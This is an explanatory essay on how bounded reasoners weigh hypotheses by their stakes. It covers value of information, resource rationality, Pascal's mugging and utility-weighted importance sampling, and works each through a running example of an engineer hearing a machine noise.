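# How weighting hypotheses by their stakes biases the beliefs of bounded reasoners

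## Belief, value and limited computation

A bounded reasoner is a person, animal or machine that must decide with limited time, memory, data or computation. It cannot examine every possibility, so it often does well to examine those with the highest stakes. A doctor with ten minutes, for example, checks for a rare fatal condition before a common one that clears up without treatment. But if dangerous possibilities get more thought, more imagined examples and more tests than harmless ones, the reasoner may overestimate how probable the dangerous ones are, or may never find out how often the harmless explanation is right. The question is when attention to high stakes distorts belief, and when the reasoner can correct the distortion.

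### An engineer hears a noise

Suppose an engineer hears a strange noise in a machine. The noise may be harmless, or it may come from a worn part or a cracked shaft. Her credence in each hypothesis is the probability she assigns to it. She can keep the machine running, or stop it and inspect it.

| Cause of the noise | Credence | Payoff of running on | Payoff of stopping | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
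| Harmless | 0.90 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Worn part | 0.09 | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| Cracked shaft | 0.01 | −2000 | −5 | 1995 |

The last column gives the stakes of each hypothesis, meaning how much the payoffs of the available actions differ if that hypothesis is true. An action's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs under the different hypotheses, weighted by her credence in each. For running on, that is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−2000) = −20.9. Stopping has a payoff of −5 under every hypothesis, so she should stop, even though she is 90% confident that nothing is wrong. Of the 20.9 units she expects to lose by running on, 20 come from the hypothesis she thinks least likely.

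An ideal reasoner updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule, which makes her new credence in a hypothesis proportional to her old credence times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the engineer feels a tremor that is ten times as likely with a cracked shaft as with either of the other causes. Her credence in the crack rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. Payoffs play no part in that calculation. If a crack would wreck twice as much equipment, so that the payoff from running on with one was −4000, she would have a stronger reason to stop, but her credence in the crack should stay the same.

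This is the separation of belief and value, in which evidence alone determines the credences and payoffs matter only when the reasoner chooses an action. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) explains that the posterior (the credences after the evidence is in) does not depend on the losses, so one can compute it before knowing what decision will follow, then pick the action with the lowest expected loss. Statisticians take this two-step procedure for granted. An ideal reasoner loses nothing by working in this order, and she can reuse the credences for other decisions. The engineer's three numbers, if they are right, can help a colleague decide how many spare shafts to order. Such reuse is safe only because the engineer did not adjust the numbers to suit the first decision.

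### When the calculation is only approximate

All of this assumes that the reasoner has the exact posterior. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, point out that one can compute it only for simple models, and that separating inference from decision is no longer optimal once the posterior is approximate. This ideal is demanding even when no evidence is missing. In *Resource Rationality* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Icard repeats an old example in which a perfectly rational person offered a bet on the millionth digit of π would have to put any amount of money on 5, because the answer follows from the definition of π. Real reasoners approximate, so they make errors, and some errors do more harm than others.

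In the machine example, forgetting the worn part misplaces nine times as much probability as forgetting the crack, but does no harm. If the engineer is in a hurry and forgets the worn part, its 0.09 goes to "harmless". She calculates an expected value of −20 for running on instead of −20.9, and stops anyway. If she forgets the crack, its 0.01 goes to "harmless". She then calculates −0.9, runs on, and does worse by 15.9 units on average than if she had stopped.

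Ordinary approximation methods don't protect against the more harmful kind of error, and some are prone to it. One natural method is to imagine a few outcomes, drawn according to their real probabilities, and average their payoffs. An engineer who imagines ten outcomes this way has about a nine-in-ten chance of missing a crack that has a 1% probability. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu work through a more extreme case in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Their gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units, and every other outcome gains or loses at most one unit. The gamble loses about 1000 units on average, but a decision-maker would have to simulate almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

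Replacing a complicated posterior with a simpler one can go wrong in a similar way. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues imagine the operator of a nuclear plant who does not know its temperature. Running the plant above a critical temperature causes a meltdown, while shutting it down causes a moderate loss at any temperature. The operator's posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point, and she wants to replace it with a single bell curve. The usual method is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. Minimising it in one direction gives a curve that sits on the large hump and ignores the small one. Minimising it in the other direction gives a wider curve that matches the posterior's mean and spread but still understates the chance of overheating, so the operator keeps the plant running when she should shut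 it down. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues then fit the curve by minimising the extra expected loss, under the true posterior, of the decision it leads to. This curve gives the right decision but does not describe the temperature accurately, and since there are only two possible actions, infinitely many other curves would do equally well.

Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, defines an approximate posterior as adequate for a decision if the action that looks best under it has an expected loss, calculated from the true posterior, within a tolerance ε of the lowest achievable. If the engineer keeps her credence in the worn part at 0.09, any credence in the crack above roughly 0.002 makes her stop, which is the right choice. A credence of 0.003 is therefore adequate, though it is less than a third of the correct figure, and so is a credence of 0.5. A credence of 0.001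 is inadequate unless ε is at least 15.9. An engineer who thought half of all such noises meant a cracked shaft would make the right choice about this machine, but her colleague, relying on that figure, would order far too many shafts. Plummer deliberately ties adequacy to a single task, and notes that someone who needs one posterior to serve several losses can impose stricter requirements.

Bounded reasoners may not have to give up the separation between belief and value. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) argues that fitting the posterior to the losses takes a lot of computation, requires knowing the losses in advance and usually brings little improvement. It proposes leaving the approximate posterior as it is, whatever method produced it, and replacing the textbook rule for choosing an action with one tuned to that approximation. In some of the paper's tests,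 this clearly outperformed fitting the posterior to the loss. Similarly, the engineer could keep her rough credences and, knowing that her quick methods tend to understate rare faults, stop at a lower credence than the payoffs alone would suggest. That keeps the distortion out of her beliefs. It works less well if she never thought of the crack, because her credences then don't distinguish the noises she should stop for from the rest.

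Here, a belief bias is a systematic difference between a reasoner's credences and those an ideal Bayesian would hold on the same evidence. A behavioural bias is a tendency to make one kind of error more often than another. It can occur even when the reasoner's credences are entirely accurate, as with the engineer who stops unnecessarily nine times in ten.

### Where stakes can enter

Payoffs can affect the engineer's reasoning at several points before she acts. She may think about the crack first, or only about the crack, because the stakes are high. When she imagines possible outcomes, she may picture cracks more often than they happen. If she then gives each imagined crack less weight to compensate, she is doing what statisticians call importance sampling. She may also raise her credence in the crack itself as a precaution. Payoffs can also limit her data, since an engineer who always shuts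 the machine down when she hears the noise never sees what happens if it keeps running. She may demand less evidence before acting on a crack than before acting on a worn part, or more evidence before saying she believes the machine is sound. And she may value the belief that it is sound for the comfort it gives her, regardless of what she then does with the machine.

Lowering the threshold for stopping is consistent with separating belief from value, but raising a credence for the sake of safety is not. Several of the other cases are harder to classify. Choosing what to look at, for example, is an action, so payoffs can legitimately guide it. But that choice also determines what evidence the engineer has, and she may later forget how she got it.

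### Judging a way of thinking by its results

If perfect inference is out of reach, one needs some other standard by which to call a way of thinking good or bad. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. He wanted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, to replace the all-knowing agent of economic theory with one whose information and powers of computation are those that real organisms have. A more recent and more mathematical descendant goes by the name of resource rationality. Icard states its central idea as an equation,

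V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where π is a program, meaning any procedure that leads from what an agent perceives to what it does. U is how well the agent does by following the program and C is what running it costs in time, energy, memory or anything else the agent could have used for another purpose. A program is resource-rational to the extent that V is high. The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give a version for single decisions: the best heuristic is the one with the highest expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of using it, out of those the brain is able to carry out.

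Suppose thinking through each hypothesis takes the engineer time worth one unit. If she considers all three, she stops the machine and scores −5 − 3 = −8. If she considers only the likeliest, she keeps it running and scores −21.9. If she considers only the crack, she stops it and scores −6. Thinking about the crack alone therefore scores better than thinking about everything, though it leaves her knowing less about the machine. A fixed habit of stopping at every noise like this one, without thinking, scores −5, which is better still. Icard accepts that the best program sometimes does not deliberate.

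An old objection is that the engineer would have to do this arithmetic before she could start thinking, and would also have to decide how much of it to do. Icard replies that the equation is for someone assessing her from outside, and that she need never consider it. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found most of the heuristics people use. Icard reports a weakness in this second reply. Finding the best program is often as hard as the original problem, and what is intractable for a person may also be intractable for evolution.

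The term C causes a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer ignored the crack, kept the machine running and broke it. Suppose also that she had no default habit of stopping the machine, and that thinking about a crack at all would have taken 20 units of effort instead of one. Considering the crack now scores −25 and running the machine without considering it scores −20.9, so her neglect becomes resource-rational even though the machine and her conduct are the same as before.

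In Lieder and Griffiths's method, the researcher describes the problem a mind has to solve, posits the operations available to it and the resources each one uses, derives the best procedure and compares it with what people do. If the two disagree, the researcher refines the assumptions and repeats the process. In a commentary published alongside the article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the method does not restrict what counts as a constraint. A modeller can invoke limits on time for decisions, storage for memory and effort for language, and the result may be "just-so" theorizing. They would prefer to use a single limit, on the capacity to carry information, in every domain. Davis and Marcus were blunter, writing that "in the limit, the claim is meaningless" because a brain's architecture constrains whatever it does. They also doubted that people balance effort and outcome well, and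 mentioned drunk drivers and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord.

Researchers usually estimate the penalty for computation by measuring a proxy, such as time or energy, and converting it into units of payoff. Icard notes that they often fit the conversion factor to the data, but that it has to be the same for every program, which severely limits the penalties they can invent to excuse a given behaviour. For example, an engineer who spent an hour on the worn part cannot justify ignoring the crack by saying that a minute on it would have taken too much time. However, the conversion factor does not determine which resource researchers should measure.

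Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, concedes that every agent is resource-rational, and no observation could show otherwise, if anything that impairs performance counts as a constraint. The useful question is then "Relative to what constraints is this agent optimal?" He argues that researchers should begin with as few constraints as possible and add one only when they can't explain the agent's behaviour without it, because a model with fewer constraints is easier to refute.

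This seems sound as advice on how to study minds, but it is a weaker defence of any particular bias. If every reasoner is optimal relative to some list of constraints, calling the engineer's neglect of the crack resource-rational does not excuse it until somebody has measured how much effort thinking about cracks takes her, using evidence other than her failure to do it. Even then, the measurement would justify only her way of thinking. Her credence in the crack would still be too low, and a colleague who used it to decide how many shafts to order would inherit the error.

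## Choosing which hypotheses to examine

Before she decides, the engineer can try to find out what is making the noise, but she may have time for only one question. Decision theory ranks the questions by what she would do after each possible answer. By that standard, asking about the crack may not be the best choice, even though that hypothesis has by far the highest stakes.

### What an answer is worth

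The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the method in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Other researchers had tried to apply Claude Shannon's measure of information outside communications, and Howard objected that it depends on probabilities alone. By that measure, if losing everything on the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard wanted to know what news is worth to someone with a decision to make.

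He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact before the choice. The value of information is the expected gain in payoff from learning it first:

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)],

where e runs over the possible answers, a over the available actions, and U(a) is the payoff of an action. For each answer, the reasoner finds the best action given that answer. She averages the results, using her present credences in the answers, and subtracts what she expects to get by choosing now. The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already valued samples in much the same way in 1961, and the formula works for unreliable tests as well as for clairvoyants. The clairvoyant's price is an upper limit on what any real test of the same fact can be worth.

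Suppose the engineer can ask one of three yes-or-no questions and will get a true answer.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Action after "yes" | Action after "no" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a worn part? | 0.09 | Stop | Stop | 0 |
| Is the shaft cracked? | 0.01 | Stop | Run on | 4.05 |
| Is it harmless? | 0.90 | Run on | Stop | 4.50 |

If she asks nothing, she stops and scores −5. If she asks about the crack, there is a 1% chance she learns there is one, in which case she stops and scores −5. There is a 99% chance she learns there is none, in which case she runs on, with an expected payoff of about −0.91 because the part may still be worn. The expected payoff of asking is therefore 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × (−0.91) = −0.95, which is 4.05 better than asking nothing.

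Asking about the worn part is worthless because she would stop whatever the answer. The best question is whether the harmless explanation is true, even though its stakes are only 5, against 1995 for the crack. That question is worth 4.5. A complete diagnosis would be worth the same, because after a "no" she would stop whichever part was at fault. Analysts call the value of a complete diagnosis, which is the most that any information about the fault could be worth, the value of perfect information.

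Higher stakes make a question more valuable, up to a point. Let L be the loss from running on with a cracked shaft. For L between 5 and 410, the value of asking about the crack is 0.01L − 0.05. At 410 she is indifferent between running on and stopping. Above 410 she would stop anyway, so the answer can only save her an unnecessary stop, and the value of asking stays at 4.05 however large L becomes.

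Raising the stakes can even make a test worthless. Suppose the only available test sounds an alarm for 90% of cracked shafts and 10% of sound ones. When L is 2000, she keeps running if the alarm stays silent, and the test is worth 1.65. When L is 4000, silence still leaves about a one in 900 chance of a crack, which is enough to make her stop. She would stop whatever the result, so she has no reason to do the test.

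### What a computation is worth

Thinking is another way to learn things, and it also takes time. Hay, Russell and colleagues, in *Selecting Computations* (2012), trace the idea of valuing a computation as one would value information to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who published it independently in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search. Horvitz applied it to medicine in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). He divided the value of a computation into what it adds to the physician's knowledge and its drawbacks, including the harm done by delaying treatment. A rough diagnosis can therefore be worth more than an exact one that takes longer.

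The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a formula for choosing moves in a game, which Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) restates. Let α be the estimated value of the move that looks best now. If a program thinks further about some other move, it may revise its estimate of that move to x, with probability density p(x). The expected benefit of the computation is

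∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over values of x above α.

Values below α contribute nothing, because the program would keep the move it already prefers. The program carries out whichever computation has the highest net benefit, and makes its move when no computation has a positive one. Russell tested a program of this kind at the board game Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead. His program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, while the standard program examined 4.6 million.

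Hay and colleagues treat the whole course of deliberation as one problem. If each computation costs c, and the reasoner stops after N of them and takes the action that then looks best, the value of her way of deliberating is

E[−cN + maxᵢ μᵢ],

where μᵢ is the expected payoff of action i when she stops. They prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. If each step costs the engineer one unit, she should take at most 4.5 steps on average, however terrible a cracked shaft would be. The limit applies only to the average. When the evidence keeps swinging back and forth, the best policy can occasionally deliberate for a very long time.

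They also show that no fixed ranking of questions works for every decision, because the best question for one may be useless for another. In one of their examples, an option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. If the only other option is poor, the reasoner should investigate the first, because she would otherwise choose the second and would still choose it if she learned it was worth only 0.25. If there is also a sure option worth 1, she should investigate the second, even though neither uncertain option has changed.

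These results are about thinking, where simulating a wrecked machine takes no more computation than simulating a working one. An engineer who learns by running real machines has to pay for the ones that are wrecked, and may avoid the risky options altogether.

### Why choosing the question does not bias the answer

Suppose the engineer tests for cracks after every noise and never tests for worn parts. She might seem bound to end up with an exaggerated idea of how common cracks are. An ideal Bayesian would not. Take any hypothesis H and any question to which exactly one of the answers e₁, e₂, … is true. Before she asks, the average of the credences she might end up with is

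Σₖ P(eₖ) · P(H | eₖ) = Σₖ P(H and eₖ) = P(H).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the possible answers will occur. The unreliable crack test has a 10.8% chance of sounding an alarm, which would raise her credence in a crack to about 0.083, and an 89.2% chance of staying silent, which would lower it to about 0.0011. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.01, her credence before the test.

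Payoffs don't appear in this calculation. They may determine which question she asks, but the equation holds for every question she could ask, so it holds for the one she picks. If the first answer affects what she asks next, the equation applies again from her new credence, and so on to the end of the inquiry. Even if she stops as soon as she gets a welcome answer, the average stays the same, provided she has taken every answer into account.

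The choice of question does affect how much she knows about each hypothesis. Her credences in cracks will often move close to 0 or 1, while her credences in worn parts will stay around 0.09. She is ignorant about worn parts but not biased about them. A colleague who orders spares might have preferred her to run the other test. The equation also doesn't guarantee that her initial credence of 0.01 was right, since it describes only her own expectations.

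This proof applies less directly to thinking than to testing, because thinking may change a credence without bringing any new evidence. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) that the result still holds if the reasoner trusts the change she is about to undergo. This means that her present credence in H, given that she will end up with a credence of 0.3 in H, is also 0.3. A bounded reasoner can use this condition to check herself. If the engineer knows that half an hour of thinking about cracks always leaves her more worried about them, she fails the check. She should either raise her credence before she starts or discount some of the worry afterwards.

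### Why free evidence should not hurt

Good proved in 1967 that an ideal Bayesian never lowers her expected payoff by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Skyrms describes an earlier version from Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes of the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

Schwarz goes through the proof step by step in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. If the reasoner chooses now, she has to pick one action for all the possible answers, so she gets the maximum of an average. If she waits for the answer, she can pick the best action for each one, so she gets the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima can't be smaller, because after any answer she can still take the action she would have chosen without it. So the value of information (VOI) is never negative.

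The theorem can fail when looking changes something besides the reasoner's credences. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. Schwarz mentions a reader who spoils a crime novel by looking up the villain. He also describes a psychologist who puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks a person would take without evidence about where the dollar is. Someone who picks a box without such evidence can expect to get the dollar. Someone who reads a tip that is 90% reliable will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

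Good also assumed that the reasoner knows she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. An engineer who panics at every alarm does not meet this assumption and may do better without the test.

### What the proof takes for granted

The engineer's tests will leave beliefs undistorted only if whoever uses the results knows how she chose what to test for. Suppose she hears a thousand noises, of which ten come from cracked shafts and ninety from worn parts. She tests only for cracks, so her log lists ten cracks and no worn parts. If her colleague reads it as a complete record of faults, he will order only shafts. The engineer could make the same mistake a year later if she remembers the results but forgets that she tested only for cracks.

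She also has to remember every test result. Suppose she runs the unreliable test twice, with independent errors, and gets one alarm and one silence. The alarm multiplies the odds of a crack by nine and the silence divides them by nine, so her credence should still be 0.01. If she remembers only the alarm, it will be 0.083. Alarms are more memorable than silences, and forgetting the silences would make her overestimate the hypothesis she has tested most.

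Finally, the true hypothesis has to be one of those she is considering. Suppose the noise comes from a loose bearing, which is harmless but always sets off the crack test, and she has never thought of that possibility. Three alarms raise her credence in a crack from 1% to about 88%. She updates correctly on every result, but the crack explains the alarms better than anything else on her list, so each test moves her further from the truth.

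### Questions that are useful only together

A bounded reasoner can't work out the value of every sequence of questions. A common shortcut is to value each question as if it were the last she could ask. This misses questions that are useful only in combination.

Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. Its costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs beforehand would add 1/96, and learning the rival bid would add 27/96. Learning both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the two.

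The engineer's questions combine in the same way. Asking about the worn part is worth nothing at first. Once she has ruled out a crack, she intends to run the machine, and a worn part would be a reason to stop, so the question is then worth about 0.45. Suppose asking about the crack uses resources worth 4.2, asking about the worn part uses resources worth 0.1, and she can't ask whether the noise is harmless. Neither question alone is worth the resources it uses, so an engineer who values one question at a time will ask neither. But asking about the crack and then, if there is none, about the worn part is worth 4.5 and uses resources worth about 4.3 on average.

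Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), used this shortcut in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search, though they showed that the assumption behind it does not hold in general. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the shortcut recommends another computation, the best policy does too, which means the shortcut can make a reasoner stop too soon but never too late. They propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of computations as long as they all concern a single action. In their tests with 25 possible actions, it clearly outperformed the one-step shortcut. It would find the engineer's pair of questions, because both concern what happens if she runs on.

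### The cost of deciding what to think about

The objection to resource rationality also applies to valuing questions. To work out that the question about the crack was worth 4.05, the engineer first had to consider all three hypotheses. Deciding whether that was worth the effort would have taken more thought, and so on in a regress.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the ideal as a sequential decision problem in which the states are the reasoner's beliefs and the actions are computations. The value of a computation then includes the benefit of any later computations she might do. This accounts for questions that are useful only when answered together, but it makes the regress worse, since the new problem can be harder than the original. Even for a simple choice between one known and one uncertain option, the time Hay and colleagues' method takes to compute the best policy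 grows with 1/c², where c is the penalty for each step of thought. If the penalty is a tenth as large, planning the steps can take a hundred times as long.

In practice, designers stop the regress by giving the reasoner a simple rule and doing the demanding computation beforehand. *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute* describes a recent example of training language models with a reward based on the value of computation, so that they write out extra reasoning only when it improves their expected accuracy enough. People also use simple rules, such as "check for the dangerous fault first". Such a rule may be excellent on average, but someone who follows it out of habit may not know that she is choosing what to examine based on the stakes, and then she can't allow for that when she interprets what she finds.

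### Hypotheses that nobody thinks of

None of these formulas applies to a hypothesis the reasoner has never thought of, because she has no credence to put into them. Horvitz points out that probability theory does not cover which propositions to include in a problem. For many expert systems of his day, engineers asked specialists to list everything relevant.

An engineer who overlooks the crack expects to lose only 0.9 by running on, and she puts the value of perfect information at 0.45, a tenth of the correct figure. The only question that seems useful to her is whether the part is worn, but the answer has no value once the crack is included. She could set aside some credence for "something else", but she would have to guess how bad it might be, and her decision would depend heavily on the guess.

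### Pascal's mugging

Other hypotheses come to mind easily and are hard to dismiss. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) develops a problem that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first posed. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises in return to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if his credence in it is even one in ten quadrillion, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, which is more than the wallet is worth to him. If Pascal were more sceptical, the mugger could make up for it by promising more days.

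A single mugger need not take much of Pascal's time. As with the crack, Pascal can guard against the worst mistake inexpensively, here by handing over his wallet, so finding out whether the mugger is honest is worth no more than the wallet. But if two muggers make the same offer and Pascal can pay only one, learning which of them is honest, if either is, would be worth about 100 happy days. Both muggers can raise that figure by promising more, so if Pascal ranks questions by the expected value of answering them, he will spend all his time investigating muggers.

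One reply is that utility has an upper limit, so beyond some point larger promises add almost nothing. But Kosonen (2022) finds, in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the goodness of the lives in it, a theory with such a limit will sometimes recommend a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to do so, but says the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. A 1% chance of a crack is far above a threshold of one in a million, but if the engineer lists 100,000 equally likely kinds of crack separately, each falls below it.

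The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the credence in a hypothesis according to how many people one person could affect if it were true. He reasoned that very few people can be in such a position. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might apply even to hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. The penalty also makes credences depend on something closely tied to the stakes, so it needs a justification independent of the wish to avoid paying the mugger.

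*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that every theory of how to weigh probability against value has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. Reckless theories recommend risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous enough prize. Timid theories recommend giving up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Theories that are neither must reject transitivity, which requires that an option better than a second, which is in turn better than a third, also be better than the third.

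A bounded reasoner also can't estimate such small probabilities. The engineer can check her 1% estimate for a cracked shaft against years of repair records. Pascal has no evidence for choosing between a credence of one in ten quadrillion and one a hundred times smaller, but the mugger's offer is worth 100 happy days at the first credence and one at the second.

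## Simulating and replaying the outcomes that matter most

Once the engineer has chosen which causes to consider, she still has to compare keeping the machine running with stopping it. If she imagines only a few outcomes, drawn at their real frequencies, she will probably miss the crack. With importance sampling, she imagines cracks more often than they occur and gives each one less weight to compensate, but this correction can fail completely when she imagines only a few outcomes.

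### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the true probability of a case x, f(x) the quantity to average, and q(x) the probability with which the reasoner actually draws x. Importance sampling rests on the identity

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the correction weight. If the engineer imagines a crack in 80% of her simulations when its probability is 1%, each imagined crack should count for only an eightieth of a draw. The identity holds for any q that gives some probability to every case that could occur. If she never imagines a crack, reweighting her simulations cannot account for the possibility.

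Lieder and colleagues looked for the q that gives a person the best decisions from a limited number of simulations. Their measure of a bad estimate is its expected squared error, which is the square of its bias plus its variance. With s simulations the variance shrinks as 1/s and the squared bias as 1/s², so when s is large nearly all of the error is variance. Let D(o) be the payoff of taking an action minus the payoff of not taking it if outcome o occurs, and let D̄ be the true average of D. The variance is then approximately

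(1/s) Σ p(o)² (D(o) − D̄)² / q(o),

and it is smallest when

q(o) ∝ p(o) · |D(o) − D̄|,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A person who follows this rule, which Lieder and colleagues call utility-weighted sampling, imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average.

D̄ is what she is trying to find out, so Lieder and colleagues suggest replacing it with the average from similar past decisions, or with zero if she has no reason to expect the action to be better or worse than the alternative. If she uses zero, each cause's share of the simulations depends on its credence times its stakes.

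| Cause of the noise | Credence | Running on minus stopping | Credence × stakes | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.90 | +5 | 4.50 | 18% |
| Worn part | 0.09 | −5 | 0.45 | 2% |
| Cracked shaft | 0.01 | −1995 | 19.95 | 80% |

The crack makes up 1% of real cases but 80% of imagined ones. If the engineer had known the true average, −15.9, and measured distances from it, the crack's share of imagined cases would have been exactly half, because deviations above and below an average always balance and the crack is the only outcome below the true average.

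Using zero simplifies the rest of the calculation. The correction weight for each outcome is then proportional to 1/|D|, so multiplying the weight by D leaves only a plus or minus sign. The engineer counts how many of her imagined outcomes favour each action and goes with the majority. In the long run, 82% of the outcomes she imagines favour stopping. If she imagines three outcomes this way, she makes the right decision about 91% of the time, compared with about 5% if she imagined three at their real frequencies.

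Lieder and colleagues give a more drastic example, in which someone considers playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Surviving brings a thrill worth one unit of utility, and dying loses a billion. A person who imagines outcomes at their real frequencies would have to imagine 51 of them to refuse at least 99.99% of the time. With utility-weighted sampling, imagining one outcome is enough, because that outcome is almost certain to be death.

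### Why a single sample can't be corrected

In principle, the engineer could correct even one simulation. If she simulates a crack, the exact weight is about 0.01/0.80, and multiplying it by −1995 gives −24.9. A worn part also gives −24.9, and a harmless noise gives +24.9. Over many attempts, these average to −15.9, the right answer. But she can't know that cracks make up 80% of her simulations without adding up credence times stakes for every cause, and she wouldn't need to simulate anything if she could do that.

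What she can more plausibly know are the relative weights. An imagined crack should count 1/399 as much as an imagined harmless noise, since the stakes are 399 times as high. She can use these by dividing by their total, which is called self-normalised importance sampling:

estimate = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

With a single draw this becomes w₁f(x₁)/w₁. The weight cancels, leaving f(x₁), so the correction does nothing. If the engineer uses the method to estimate how often such noises come from cracks, her estimate is 100% whenever her one draw is a crack, and 80% on average. Her average estimate of the expected loss from running on rather than stopping is about 1598 units, a hundred times too high. The roulette player expects to lose a billion units, when the true figure is about 167 million.

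More draws help, though slowly at first:

| Number of simulations | Average estimate of the chance of a crack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.05% |

When the number of simulations s is large, the bias in this example is about 0.05/s, so doubling s halves it. With fewer simulations, most of the bias comes from cases where every simulated outcome is a crack. The weights cancel again in those cases, which occur 11% of the time with ten simulations.

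The engineer still usually makes the right decision about this machine. A single simulation leads her to stop 82% of the time, even though it gives her a very inaccurate estimate of how common cracks are. Lieder and colleagues call the bias beneficial for this reason, and they are right about this decision. The bias causes problems when she or her colleague uses the uncorrected estimate for something else.

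A different objection concerns the derivation, which ignores bias on the assumption that s is large. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, point out that people often seem to rely on very few samples, and in that case the rule is no longer the best one. Writing d for an outcome's distance from the average, their replacement amounts to

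q(o) ∝ p(o) · √(d² + d/√s).

When s or d is large, the second term hardly matters, and this version is nearly the same as the original rule. When both are small, it gives ordinary outcomes more weight than Lieder and colleagues would. With two samples and a standard assumption about how people value money, it reproduces a well-known pattern in which people's attitudes to risk depend on whether they face gains or losses and on how likely these are. The original rule did not reproduce this pattern with the same assumption, although Lieder and colleagues obtained it by adding random noise to the payoffs.

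The replacement also has a flaw, because its results depend on the units used for payoffs. With one simulation and payoffs counted as above, it gives the crack 79% of the draws. If the engineer counts payoffs in thousands, the crack's share falls to 26%, though nothing else about her problem has changed. The rule needs a fixed payoff scale to produce a definite result.

### Do people overestimate extreme events?

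If memory works like utility-weighted sampling and people remember only a few cases, they should overestimate how often extreme events happen, with larger overestimates for more extreme events. To test this, Lieder and colleagues recruited 100 people online. The participants estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, with a bonus for accuracy, and rated how extreme each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the events, such as being elected president, were attention checks. The researchers excluded 22 people who failed a check and compared the other participants' estimates for the remaining 37 events with official statistics.

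Across the 37 events, the rank correlation between extremity and relative overestimation was 0.46. Participants overestimated murders roughly 160-fold and suicides about tenfold, but divorces by only 27%. They underestimated by about half how many people had moved home. But they rated a major injury or illness as 85% extreme and, if anything, slightly underestimated how common it was. For individual judgements, the correlation was only 0.14.

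These results have other explanations. The most extreme events were also among the rarest, and people tend to overestimate how often rare events happen and underestimate common ones, however serious they are. News coverage matters too. Lieder and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people overestimated causes of death more when these received more coverage. They also cite laboratory experiments by Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and others, which are better evidence because neither rarity nor news coverage can explain their results. Extreme and moderate payoffs occurred equally often in these experiments, but people remembered the extreme ones more and judged them more frequent.

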